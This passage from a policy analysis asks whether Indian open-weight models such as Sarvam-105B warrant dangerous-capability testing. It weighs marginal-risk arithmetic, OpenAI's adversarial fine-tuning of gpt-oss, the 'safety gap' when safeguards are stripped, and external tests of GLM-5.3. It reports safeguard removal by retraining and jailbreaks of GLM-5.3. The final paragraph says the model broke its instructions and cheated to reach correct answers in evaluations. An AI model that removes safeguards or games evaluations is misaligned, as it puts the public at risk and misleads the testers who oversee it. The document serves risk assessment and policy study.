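| Soket AI | Not surveyed | No benchmark score found in August, before EKA-1 | Programming, general knowledge, Indian languages |
| Gnani AI | Not surveyed | No benchmark score found in August | One test of calling software functions |
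| ZenteiQ and Tech Mahindra | Not surveyed | No benchmark score found in August | None found in August |
| Ministry, through *Inspect India Evals* | Pilot on five models, none from the current IndiaAI programme | None | Bias, public services, knowledge and culture |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute and the thirteen projects | Anvil, which tests the security of language models | No project with this as its stated subject | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, auditing |
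| Artificial Analysis | Runs a general Safety Index | None reported for Sarvam AI's models | Independent scores of Sarvam AI's general ability |

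## The case against testing: a weaker model adds little to what is already available

If someone planning a cyberattack can already download a better model than Sarvam-105B, testing Sarvam-105B for dangerous capabilities would cost money and only confirm that its release had made no difference.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing open models by their marginal risk, the extent to which they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. An open model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but if Wikipedia has the same information, the model's answer alone is not evidence of added danger. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study a "cautionary tale" because it did not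 compare what models provide with what was already available.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework's six steps from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first names a particular threat and the people who might carry it out. "Cyber risk" is too vague, because finding a flaw in software and writing malware need separate analyses, and a lone hacker has fewer resources than a state. The second and third steps are to record how much of this harm happens without open models and which defences already exist, such as spam filters and laws. The fourth is to present evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two are to consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps using the same models, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

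Kapoor and colleagues assessed marginal risk in two cases, and the result favoured openness in only one. They judged the risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because hackers had long had free tools for the job, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no evidence that attackers had used open models for it successfully. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but anyone can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the retrained model, people with no skill can use it on a phone or laptop.

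Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about cyber risk in February 2024 and made it conditional on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. That is no longer a safe assumption. Z.ai was worried enough about misuse of GLM-5.3 to let vetted security partners examine the model before publishing its weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

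Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that existing research was not enough to determine how much risk open models add in most areas. People who favour open release sometimes cite the paper as if it had shown that open models add little risk, which is a stronger claim. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still complain that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

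### The argument as arithmetic

Kapoor and colleagues use words, but one line of arithmetic expresses the same comparison:

added harm = Σ n × [max(b, m) − b] × H

The sum runs over groups of attackers. For each group, n is the number of attempts per year, b is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the best tool the group would otherwise use, m is the chance with the new model, and H is the harm from one success. The formula uses max(b, m) because attackers who find the new model worse can keep using their old tool, so the bracket can be zero but never negative.

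The table gives an example. All of its numbers are invented.

| Attackers | n | b | H | m, model A | Harm added by A | m, model B | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraudsters | 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | 1.5% | 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| Skilled hacking crews | 200 | 10% | $2 million | 8% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Would-be biological attackers | 2 | 0.10% | $10 billion | 0.08% | 0 | 0.12% | $4 million |

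Before either release, these groups cause an expected $70 million of harm a year ($10 million, $40 million and $20 million). Model A is worse than the existing tools for everyone, so max(b, m) equals b in every row, each bracket is zero, and the total stays at $70 million. Because the brackets are zero, this result holds for any n and H, and nobody has to guess how many people want to build a biological weapon or how many would die. Those guesses are the least reliable part of any risk estimate, so avoiding them gives the argument most of its strength.

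Model B is identical to Model A except that it raises the chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. It adds $4 million of expected harm a year, although it is a worse tool for 10,200 of the 10,202 attempts. An average score across many tests would not show this.

The formula also assumes that an attacker uses only one of the two tools, but an attacker could use both. Suppose a hacking crew in the example tries model A whenever its usual tool fails. If the two tools failed independently, at least one would succeed 17.2% of the time (1 − 0.90 × 0.92), compared with 10% for the usual tool alone. Real models probably fail on many of the same problems, because they learn from similar data. Attackers can also already switch between dozens of open models, so one more weak model should add much less than the independent case implies. Still, a model that is weaker on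 average can add something, because it can sometimes solve a problem that a stronger one cannot.

The baseline for Sarvam-105B is what attackers can already get from other models, and it is high and rising. They can choose gpt-oss-120B, GLM-5.3 or Mistral's ML4. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. India's best model in March 2026 was about level with mid-range foreign models from the first half of 2025. Unless Sarvam AI closes that gap, most attackers will probably continue to have access to more capable models than Sarvam's.

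Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models. For releases well below the frontier, they ask only for "lighter-touch measures such as simplified evaluation" and self-governance by industry and the open-source community. Z.ai publishes open models and gains from light rules, so the recommendation warrants some caution. But it follows directly from how little a weaker model adds to what is already available, and India would struggle to justify heavier demands on Sarvam AI than the developers of the leading open models face.

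### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and object that developers of open models usually report only refusal rates.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to train a model like gpt-oss-120B from scratch. In that role, they first trained gpt-oss-120B to comply with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. They next trained it further in biology, using specialist material and practice at searching the web, and in cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver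 must break a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
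|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that papers often leave out | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

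SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search, but it did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

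On cybersecurity tasks, the extra training barely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, which required chaining many steps together, no model succeeded without hints. Repeated attempts helped a little, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that raising the success rate on professional-level challenges to 75% would take about 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a bank's network.

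OpenAI was judging its own product and used the results in deciding to release it, so it had an obvious interest in reassuring results. But Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Still, most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, and the cyber training included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss-120B was not a large step up in August 2025, but weaker evidence about the most an attacker with better tools could get out of the model.

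### Whether Sarvam-105B can borrow the result

This result could extend to an untested model by comparison. If Sarvam-105B is no better than gpt-oss-120B after both have had hostile training, and the hostile-trained gpt-oss-120B is roughly at or below o3, which is below High, then Sarvam-105B is below High too. Nobody has tested the first comparison, but general benchmark scores give it some support.

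Sarvam AI's own figures put Sarvam-105B and gpt-oss-120B close to parity, with gpt-oss-120B ahead on more tests. Independent results show a wider gap, which is more reassuring about risk. In Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), Sarvam-105B scored 18 on a general index and gpt-oss-120B scored 33. Sarvam-105B did worse still on TerminalBench Hard, a test of difficult programming tasks carried out through the command line. It completed 1.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air, a model of the same size. Breaking into systems involves a lot of command-line work, so this is probably the most relevant public score for cyber risk that any Indian model has.

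Sarvam-105B also gave many wrong answers where it could have declined to answer. This makes it less useful to anyone attempting difficult laboratory work, particularly a novice who can't spot the mistakes. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores don't capture how often a model invents answers, so the gap in usefulness between the two models may be larger than test results suggest.

European rules already allow a version of this borrowing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. A company can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company whose model counts as "similarly safe or safer" can also avoid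 having to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the company has to make the case for its own model, and pointing to another model of about the same size isn't enough.

Sarvam AI could make a fairly good case for the weights it released in March, though there are several weak points.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss-120B's training data and roughly halved several biological datasets. Sarvam AI mentions general web text and specialised knowledge in its account of its own training data, but no such filter. The two models could therefore differ in what they know about pathogens even if their general scores are equal. Evidence is mixed on how much removing biological data matters. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had trained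 on the full amount of biological data, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. But Casper and colleagues point to other recent work in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

Web search is a second weak point in the argument. Most of the gains in OpenAI's biology experiment came from removing refusals and letting the model browse. Sarvam AI's comparison with gpt-oss-120B gives no score for OpenAI's model on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, so it leaves out one of the abilities that mattered most. Sarvam AI's release does report BrowseComp scores of 49.5 for Sarvam-105B and 3.2 for DeepSeek R1-0528, one of OpenAI's baselines. That comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek's model, which came out before developers routinely trained models to search, but it shows that Sarvam-105B is stronger than at least one baseline on at least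 one ability.

The November update is more serious because the independent scores above are from April. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected abilities after any material change to later-stage training or to a model's use of tools. By that standard, a result borrowed for the March weights does not apply to 105B-1711 until somebody repeats the comparison.

### Where the argument could fail

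A weaker model adds no harm only if attackers choose the best tool they can get, that tool stays available, and general benchmark scores track dangerous ability well enough to show which tool is best.

Availability is the safest of these assumptions. People download gpt-oss-120B more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, according to Casper and colleagues, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. Owners of closed models, by contrast, can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw from a country. India's fear of losing access to foreign models is in some tension with the claim that attackers will always have access to them, but the tension mostly disappears if the baseline consists of weights that people have already downloaded.

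The assumption that attackers choose the best tool is less reliable, because many people use whatever they already have. A small-time fraudster may never have heard of GLM-5.3 but have Sarvam AI's assistant, Indus, on his phone. Without Indus, he might have used a search engine. His b is then his chance of success with a search engine, and Sarvam-105B could easily give him a better chance even though it is far from the best model in the world. Because b depends on what a particular attacker would have done without the model, the formula has a separate row for each group.

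The objection that people may not seek out the most capable model is strongest for the least serious harms, since someone prepared to spend months on a biological attack would presumably compare models first. Sarvam AI can also monitor Indus, because it runs the service itself. Someone with only a laptop can't run the largest open models, but could still choose a higher-scoring model than Sarvam's at a similar size. Among models of about 30 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam-30B a score of 12, compared with 22 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

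The weakest assumption is that general scores track dangerous ability, though they clearly do to some extent. When gpt-oss failed OpenAI's cyber tests, the causes were mostly ordinary, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning working approaches too early. A model with those problems will be bad at hacking regardless of its security knowledge, and Sarvam-105B's score on TerminalBench Hard suggests that it had similar problems in April.

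But in the same study, gpt-oss clearly beat the open models on one of the four biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, even before the extra training. On the other three, the retrained model was close to at least one of the open models. Anyone judging from those three tests would have underestimated its skill at rescuing failed experiments, which may matter a good deal to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Wallace and colleagues warn that the model's ranking depends on which test is used.

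Agarwal and Jain found no cybersecurity scores for Indian models, so nobody can check the inference directly for cybersecurity. It is reasonably safe for Sarvam-105B, which scores well below its peers in independent tests, but much less safe for a specialised model like EKA-1. In the invented example, model B would look as harmless as model A to anyone who saw only general scores.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push capability to a dangerous level even if no single release made a clear jump, and Tse and colleagues say much the same. Suppose each developer may release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the best model already available. After fifteen such releases, that chance has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), yet each developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little. A country that looked only at marginal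 risk would therefore have no grounds to object to any of the releases.

This is a good reason for the world to track absolute risk. It has less force against Sarvam-105B, because releases that stay below the best available model don't raise the baseline, however many there are. It would begin to apply if an Indian release came close to the best open model in some dangerous field, but nobody would know when that had happened without a comparison in that field.

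Kapoor and colleagues admit that the framework can't account for unforeseen dangers and doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. If a sovereign model gives Indian schools and courts a useful tool in their own languages, a small added risk may well be worth accepting. The benefits matter less for the decision to test than for the decision to release, because testing takes none of them away unless it delays the release or finds a dangerous capability.

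### Everyday harms and scarce evaluators

Someone who accepts that Sarvam-105B might add a little risk could still argue that India's few AI evaluators have more urgent work than testing it. Fraud and deepfakes already hurt people in India, while no one has reported a biological attack assisted by an Indian model.

The government's priorities are consistent with this argument. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to concentrate on safety in the use of AI, and called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He also raised cybersecurity, psychological disorders and harm to users. In February the government had already given online platforms three hours to remove AI-generated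 material that a court or competent authority had flagged.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework gives this ordering some support. They worked through two cases and found considerable marginal risk in one, the making of fake sexual images. An evaluator with time for only one of the two should have picked that one in 2024. Deepfake work also produces results sooner, because investigators can collect real cases and see whether a detector catches them.

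Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for AI risks. This weakens the argument based on the shortage of evaluators. If developers are responsible, companies such as Sarvam AI or Soket AI would run the tests with their own engineers, and the state would need only enough people to check the results. The government's priorities may also be shifting. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the paper had not appeared by 6 December and that the ministry gave those developments as a reason for the delay.

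The question of what India should test predates the current models. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for a national AI safety institute in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (June 2024), when Britain's institute had already tested five models. They thought Indian industry would support the idea because a country able to test models itself could resist burdensome regulation and align its standards with those of foreign markets.

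*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) found Indian opinion divided on an AI safety institute. Supporters said an institute set up on India's own terms could give the global South a voice in setting norms. Sceptics in industry and government asked whether it would become one more regulatory bureaucracy, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to. Access to computing power mattered to Indian negotiators at least as much as safety did. Chaudhuri favoured a hub at a leading university or incubator, clearly separate from domestic regulation, where technologists from India, Kenya or Germany could work on uses of AI in farming, water and health.

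The sceptics' complaint is fair against a copy of a British or American testing programme, but weaker against testing in general, because knowing what an Indian model can do is useful to India whatever foreign governments think. Supporters of an institute told Chaudhuri that the expertise to test AI systems was "not necessarily available within the government". That is a reason to use the available people carefully and also to start small, since a government that never tests anything will not acquire the skill.

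The value of a test can be estimated roughly, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new release resembles model B in the earlier example, adding $4 million of expected harm a year, and a 50% chance that its developer would hold the release back if a test revealed this. A test that reliably caught the problem would then be worth about $40,000 for each year of harm avoided (0.02 × 0.5 × $4 million). That would not justify a large trial with human participants, but it could justify a modest automated comparison. The estimate depends heavily on the 2% figure, which should be lower for a general model that trails its peers in every area and higher for one built for security work.

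The main reply to the argument from scarcity is that a first screening test needs few resources. Wallace and colleagues kept some of their test material private but also used public tools, including the open-source cyber benchmark Cybench and published biology questions. The state already has software that could run such tests. Artificial Analysis had independent general scores for both Sarvam models by 2 April, within about a month of their release. Screening also needs different people from deepfake work, so it would take few evaluators away from the harms Vaishnaw listed.

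A screening test can overstate a model's capability if the published questions were in its training data, and understate it if the model refuses to answer or is prompted badly. OpenAI's released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it declined to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. Testers of an Indian model would therefore need a version that doesn't refuse. They would also have to give the best comparable open model the same tests in the same way, because the argument against testing depends on how the two compare.

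## The case for testing models whose weights are released

Sarvam AI can shut down its assistant, Indus, if people start using it for crime, but it cannot shut down Sarvam-105B, because copies of the weights are on computers the company knows nothing about. A developer that releases weights openly loses most of the usual ways to deal with a danger it discovers late, so the best time to test for dangers is before release, even if the model is well behind the frontier.

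People can already download stronger open models, mostly Chinese ones. This weakens much of the case for testing, though some parts more than others.

### No way to recall the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120B, because anyone can keep that model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as having "no undo button". Sarvam AI no longer offers Sarvam-M through its online service, but anyone who downloaded the weights can still run it.

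People can also make a model more dangerous long after its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training, according to the model card *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company had expected. But when OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120B extra cyber training, the model barely improved. This contrast suggests that the amount and quality of the training matter a lot. A test on release day therefore can't show what somebody might make of the same weights two years later with better methods. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to leave a wider margin of safety than developers of closed ones, partly because developers can't add protections to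 open models after release.

An attacker able to do that sort of training would presumably start from GLM-5.3 rather than Sarvam-105B. The added risk from a release is also less permanent than the release. If an Indian model turned out to be unusually good at some dangerous task and a better open model appeared nine months later, most of the added risk would end then, even though the Indian weights stayed online. This limits the harm from a mistake, at least while foreign developers keep publishing their weights.

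### Nobody to notice misuse

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot check who uses downloaded copies, and usually cannot trace an attack back to the model. Z.ai acknowledged this when it announced GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Download counts are a poor substitute for monitoring. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, so the model spread quickly, but these figures don't show who is using it or for what. Evidence of misuse mostly has to come from the victims. Axios mentions one such case: researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

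*Beyond the Binary* says that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warns against mistaking this for evidence of safety. That seems slightly too strong. Millions of downloads without a known catastrophe are some evidence of safety, especially for weaker models, which have been available longest. But this record is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model, because nobody can see the failed attempts.

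Criminals can already run GLM-5.3 unobserved, so Sarvam-105B gives them no new way to hide. But someone who needs secrecy will avoid closed models, however good they are, because their use can be monitored. For that person, Sarvam-105B should be compared with the best open model.

### The safety gap

Open release also lets users remove a model's safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers are separate from the model, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but users can undo that with further training. Altered copies of open models that no longer refuse such requests already circulate online.

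The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards working and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured it for two families of open models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, which ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model's knowledge with almost 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that an attacker would need. They also wrote 1,111 plainly harmful requests and counted how often each model complied. Multiplying the two results gives a rough measure:

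effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests, but versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The table applies those two limits to the smallest and largest Llama models, so its figures are illustrative rather than exact.

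| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology questions | about 55% | about 85% |
| Capability with safeguards (5% compliance) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Capability without safeguards (95% compliance) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, because safety training had taught the models to refuse requests without erasing the underlying knowledge. When tested with safeguards on, the smallest and largest models looked about equally safe, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues call such tests misleading for open models. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception and complied with harmful requests much more often than the others, even with its safeguards on.

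The measure probably understates how fast the gap grows. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of four-option questions right, so 55% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers ((55 − 25) / 75), and 85% to knowing 80%. With that correction, the gap doubles from about 0.36 to 0.72.

There is also reason for caution, because the study covered only two model families, with fairly light safeguards, and a model might do worse on real weapons questions than on harmless ones about the same science. It is also hard to say where Sarvam-105B would fall, because it is a mixture of experts and the models in the study are dense. Still, larger models usually know more, and it would be odd if Indian ones were an exception.

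Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both note that further training on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse. An Indian bank that adapted Sarvam-30B to answer customers' questions could unintentionally make it less safe.

A capability test of an open model therefore has to cover the model without its safeguards, because a determined attacker can get it that way. Government testers already work roughly like this. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 against closed American models. The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Comparing an Indian model without safeguards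 to a foreign one that still refuses would produce a false alarm.

A tester who removes a model's safeguards might also damage the model and mistake the damage for a lack of ability. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards in two ways. One typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other had almost no effect on it.

None of this makes Sarvam-105B more dangerous than the open models that are already available, because users can remove their safeguards too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but the British institute also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open models.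 The safety gap is a strong reason to test models without safeguards, but it does little to show that an Indian release adds risk.

### Which attackers could use an Indian model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. But these attackers could range from an angry student to a state weapons programme, and a model may help some of them even if it is useless to others.

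*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that they could not choose the attacker afterwards to suit the result. Zhang considers this especially urgent for open models because their release is irreversible and the developer has to anticipate misuse beforehand.

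Infrastructure matters a lot for a model the size of Sarvam-105B because all its parameters normally have to fit in memory. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. Compression can reduce this to one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality.

| Memory for the weights alone, in gigabytes | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| Sarvam-105B | 212 | 106 | 53 |
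| GLM-5.3 (753 billion parameters) | 1,506 | 753 | 377 |

A high-end gaming graphics card has about 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so Sarvam-105B will not fit on one even at 4 bits per parameter. It could run more slowly from the ordinary memory of a good desktop computer, which is practical because the model uses only about a tenth of its parameters on each token. Retraining it takes much more memory than running it. The cost of the hardware probably excludes most casual offenders, but not a criminal group with a few thousand dollars.

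GLM-5.3 is far more demanding, requiring at least 217 gigabytes even with very heavy compression, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running and retraining the largest open models concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. This is reassuring about GLM-5.3, but it weakens the claim that everyone already has something better than an Indian model. Some people can run Sarvam-105B but not GLM-5.3, and their baseline is the best model that fits on their machine.

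Applying Zhang's attributes to the Indian models gives roughly the following picture. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Attacker | What they could run privately | What an Indian model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with a phone and no technical skill | Almost nothing | Some help through Indus, where Sarvam AI can watch for misuse |
| Amateur with a gaming computer | Models of about 30 billion parameters | Little, since foreign models of that size score higher than Sarvam-30B |
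| Small group with a good workstation | Models of about 100 billion parameters | Something only if Sarvam-105B beats gpt-oss-120B or newer rivals at the task |
| Well-funded hacking crew | GLM-5.3 on its own or rented servers | Almost nothing |
| State programme | Any open model, and perhaps its own | Almost nothing |

Attackers who lack the hardware to run an open model can pay a company to run it for them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can easily afford those prices, but they leave payment records and depend on a company that could notice the misuse and close their account.

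Testing Sarvam-105B would therefore be most informative about the workstation group, and the natural comparison is with other models of about the same size. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers may therefore be unable to prove Sarvam-105B safe, but they could answer the narrower question of whether it helps this group more than gpt-oss-120B does.

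### Small additions across many releases

Three open releases from the summer of 2026 help in judging the worry that small additions build up from one release to the next. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench in June, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 in August, so the best open model's score more than doubled in about ten weeks. The British and American institutes got almost the same results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

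This only partly fits the worry, because most of the rise came from GLM-5.3, and its maker noticed. No Indian model contributed to the rise, and today's Indian models are too far behind to contribute, except perhaps among models that fit on a workstation.

Weaker releases could also add up because each one gives other developers another base model, which they may specialise, translate or combine with new tools. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. If an Indian start-up built a security tool on Sarvam-105B and another company adapted that tool, each might think it had not made a new model that needed testing. Testing Sarvam-105B itself would at least give both companies results to start from.

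### What happens if stronger models are withheld

The claim that stronger open models are available depends on foreign companies continuing to publish them. Z.ai, one of the most important of these companies, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to assess and strengthen their security. Meanwhile, selected partners could use the model under controlled conditions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote its framework for open models with Z.ai, so his claim does not come from a detached observer.

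Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. It had used the two weeks for additional safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so nearly every potential attacker is exempt. Z.ai had also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Anthropic later got past the safeguards, which suggests that this restriction did little once people had the weights.

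A two-week delay makes no practical difference for Sarvam-105B, because attackers still have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which are both far stronger. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing tomorrow, the baseline would stop rising but not fall.

A halt would matter more for later Indian models. Suppose foreign developers published nothing stronger than GLM-5.3, and Indian developers needed eighteen months from its release to match it. By early 2028, an Indian model could be the most capable downloadable model, although it might still be far behind the closed frontier. The argument that attackers already had something better would no longer apply.

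Indian models could take the lead sooner among smaller models. By Sarvam AI's own figures, Sarvam-105B already performed close to gpt-oss-120B and other models of similar size. If foreign companies kept publishing very large models but stopped releasing ones that run on a workstation, the next Sarvam model might become the best available to people with modest hardware. There is little sign of this yet, since Google and Alibaba have recently released small models that beat Indian ones.

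A general halt seems unlikely soon, because the supply comes from several countries and Z.ai went ahead after two weeks, but it is plausible. The US government appears to be considering ways to regulate open models as they approach closed ones, according to Axios, and developers have more reason to hesitate as their models get better at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. With a gap of six to seven months, the next open release could match closed models that their makers had restricted for safety reasons. India would be unwise to rely on the current baseline for models it releases in a year or two.

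### What openness gives in return

Open release has substantial benefits, some of which come from the same features as its risks. Because the developer cannot recall the model, it cannot take it away from an Indian court or hospital that relies on it. Users can keep confidential data on their own machines and adapt the model to a language its developer neglected. AISI adds that some safety research needs access to the weights.

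Defenders benefit as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, according to Axios. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that its abilities can help people protect their systems. But if Sarvam-105B adds little for attackers because GLM-5.3 is better at hacking, it probably adds little for Indian defenders too. Its main benefits are likely to be in language and public services.

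Openness also allows outsiders to test a model without its developer's consent. They have done so repeatedly in 2026:

| Model | Weights public | Tester | Results published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI | 8 July | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July | AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 4 days before the planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | CAISI | 17 September | 20 days after |
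| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Anthropic | 29 September | 32 days after |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 days after |

These tests produced useful information. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed Anthropic model released in February. Japan's institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, which completed some multistage attacks. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. Testers therefore need to check how a model got its score.

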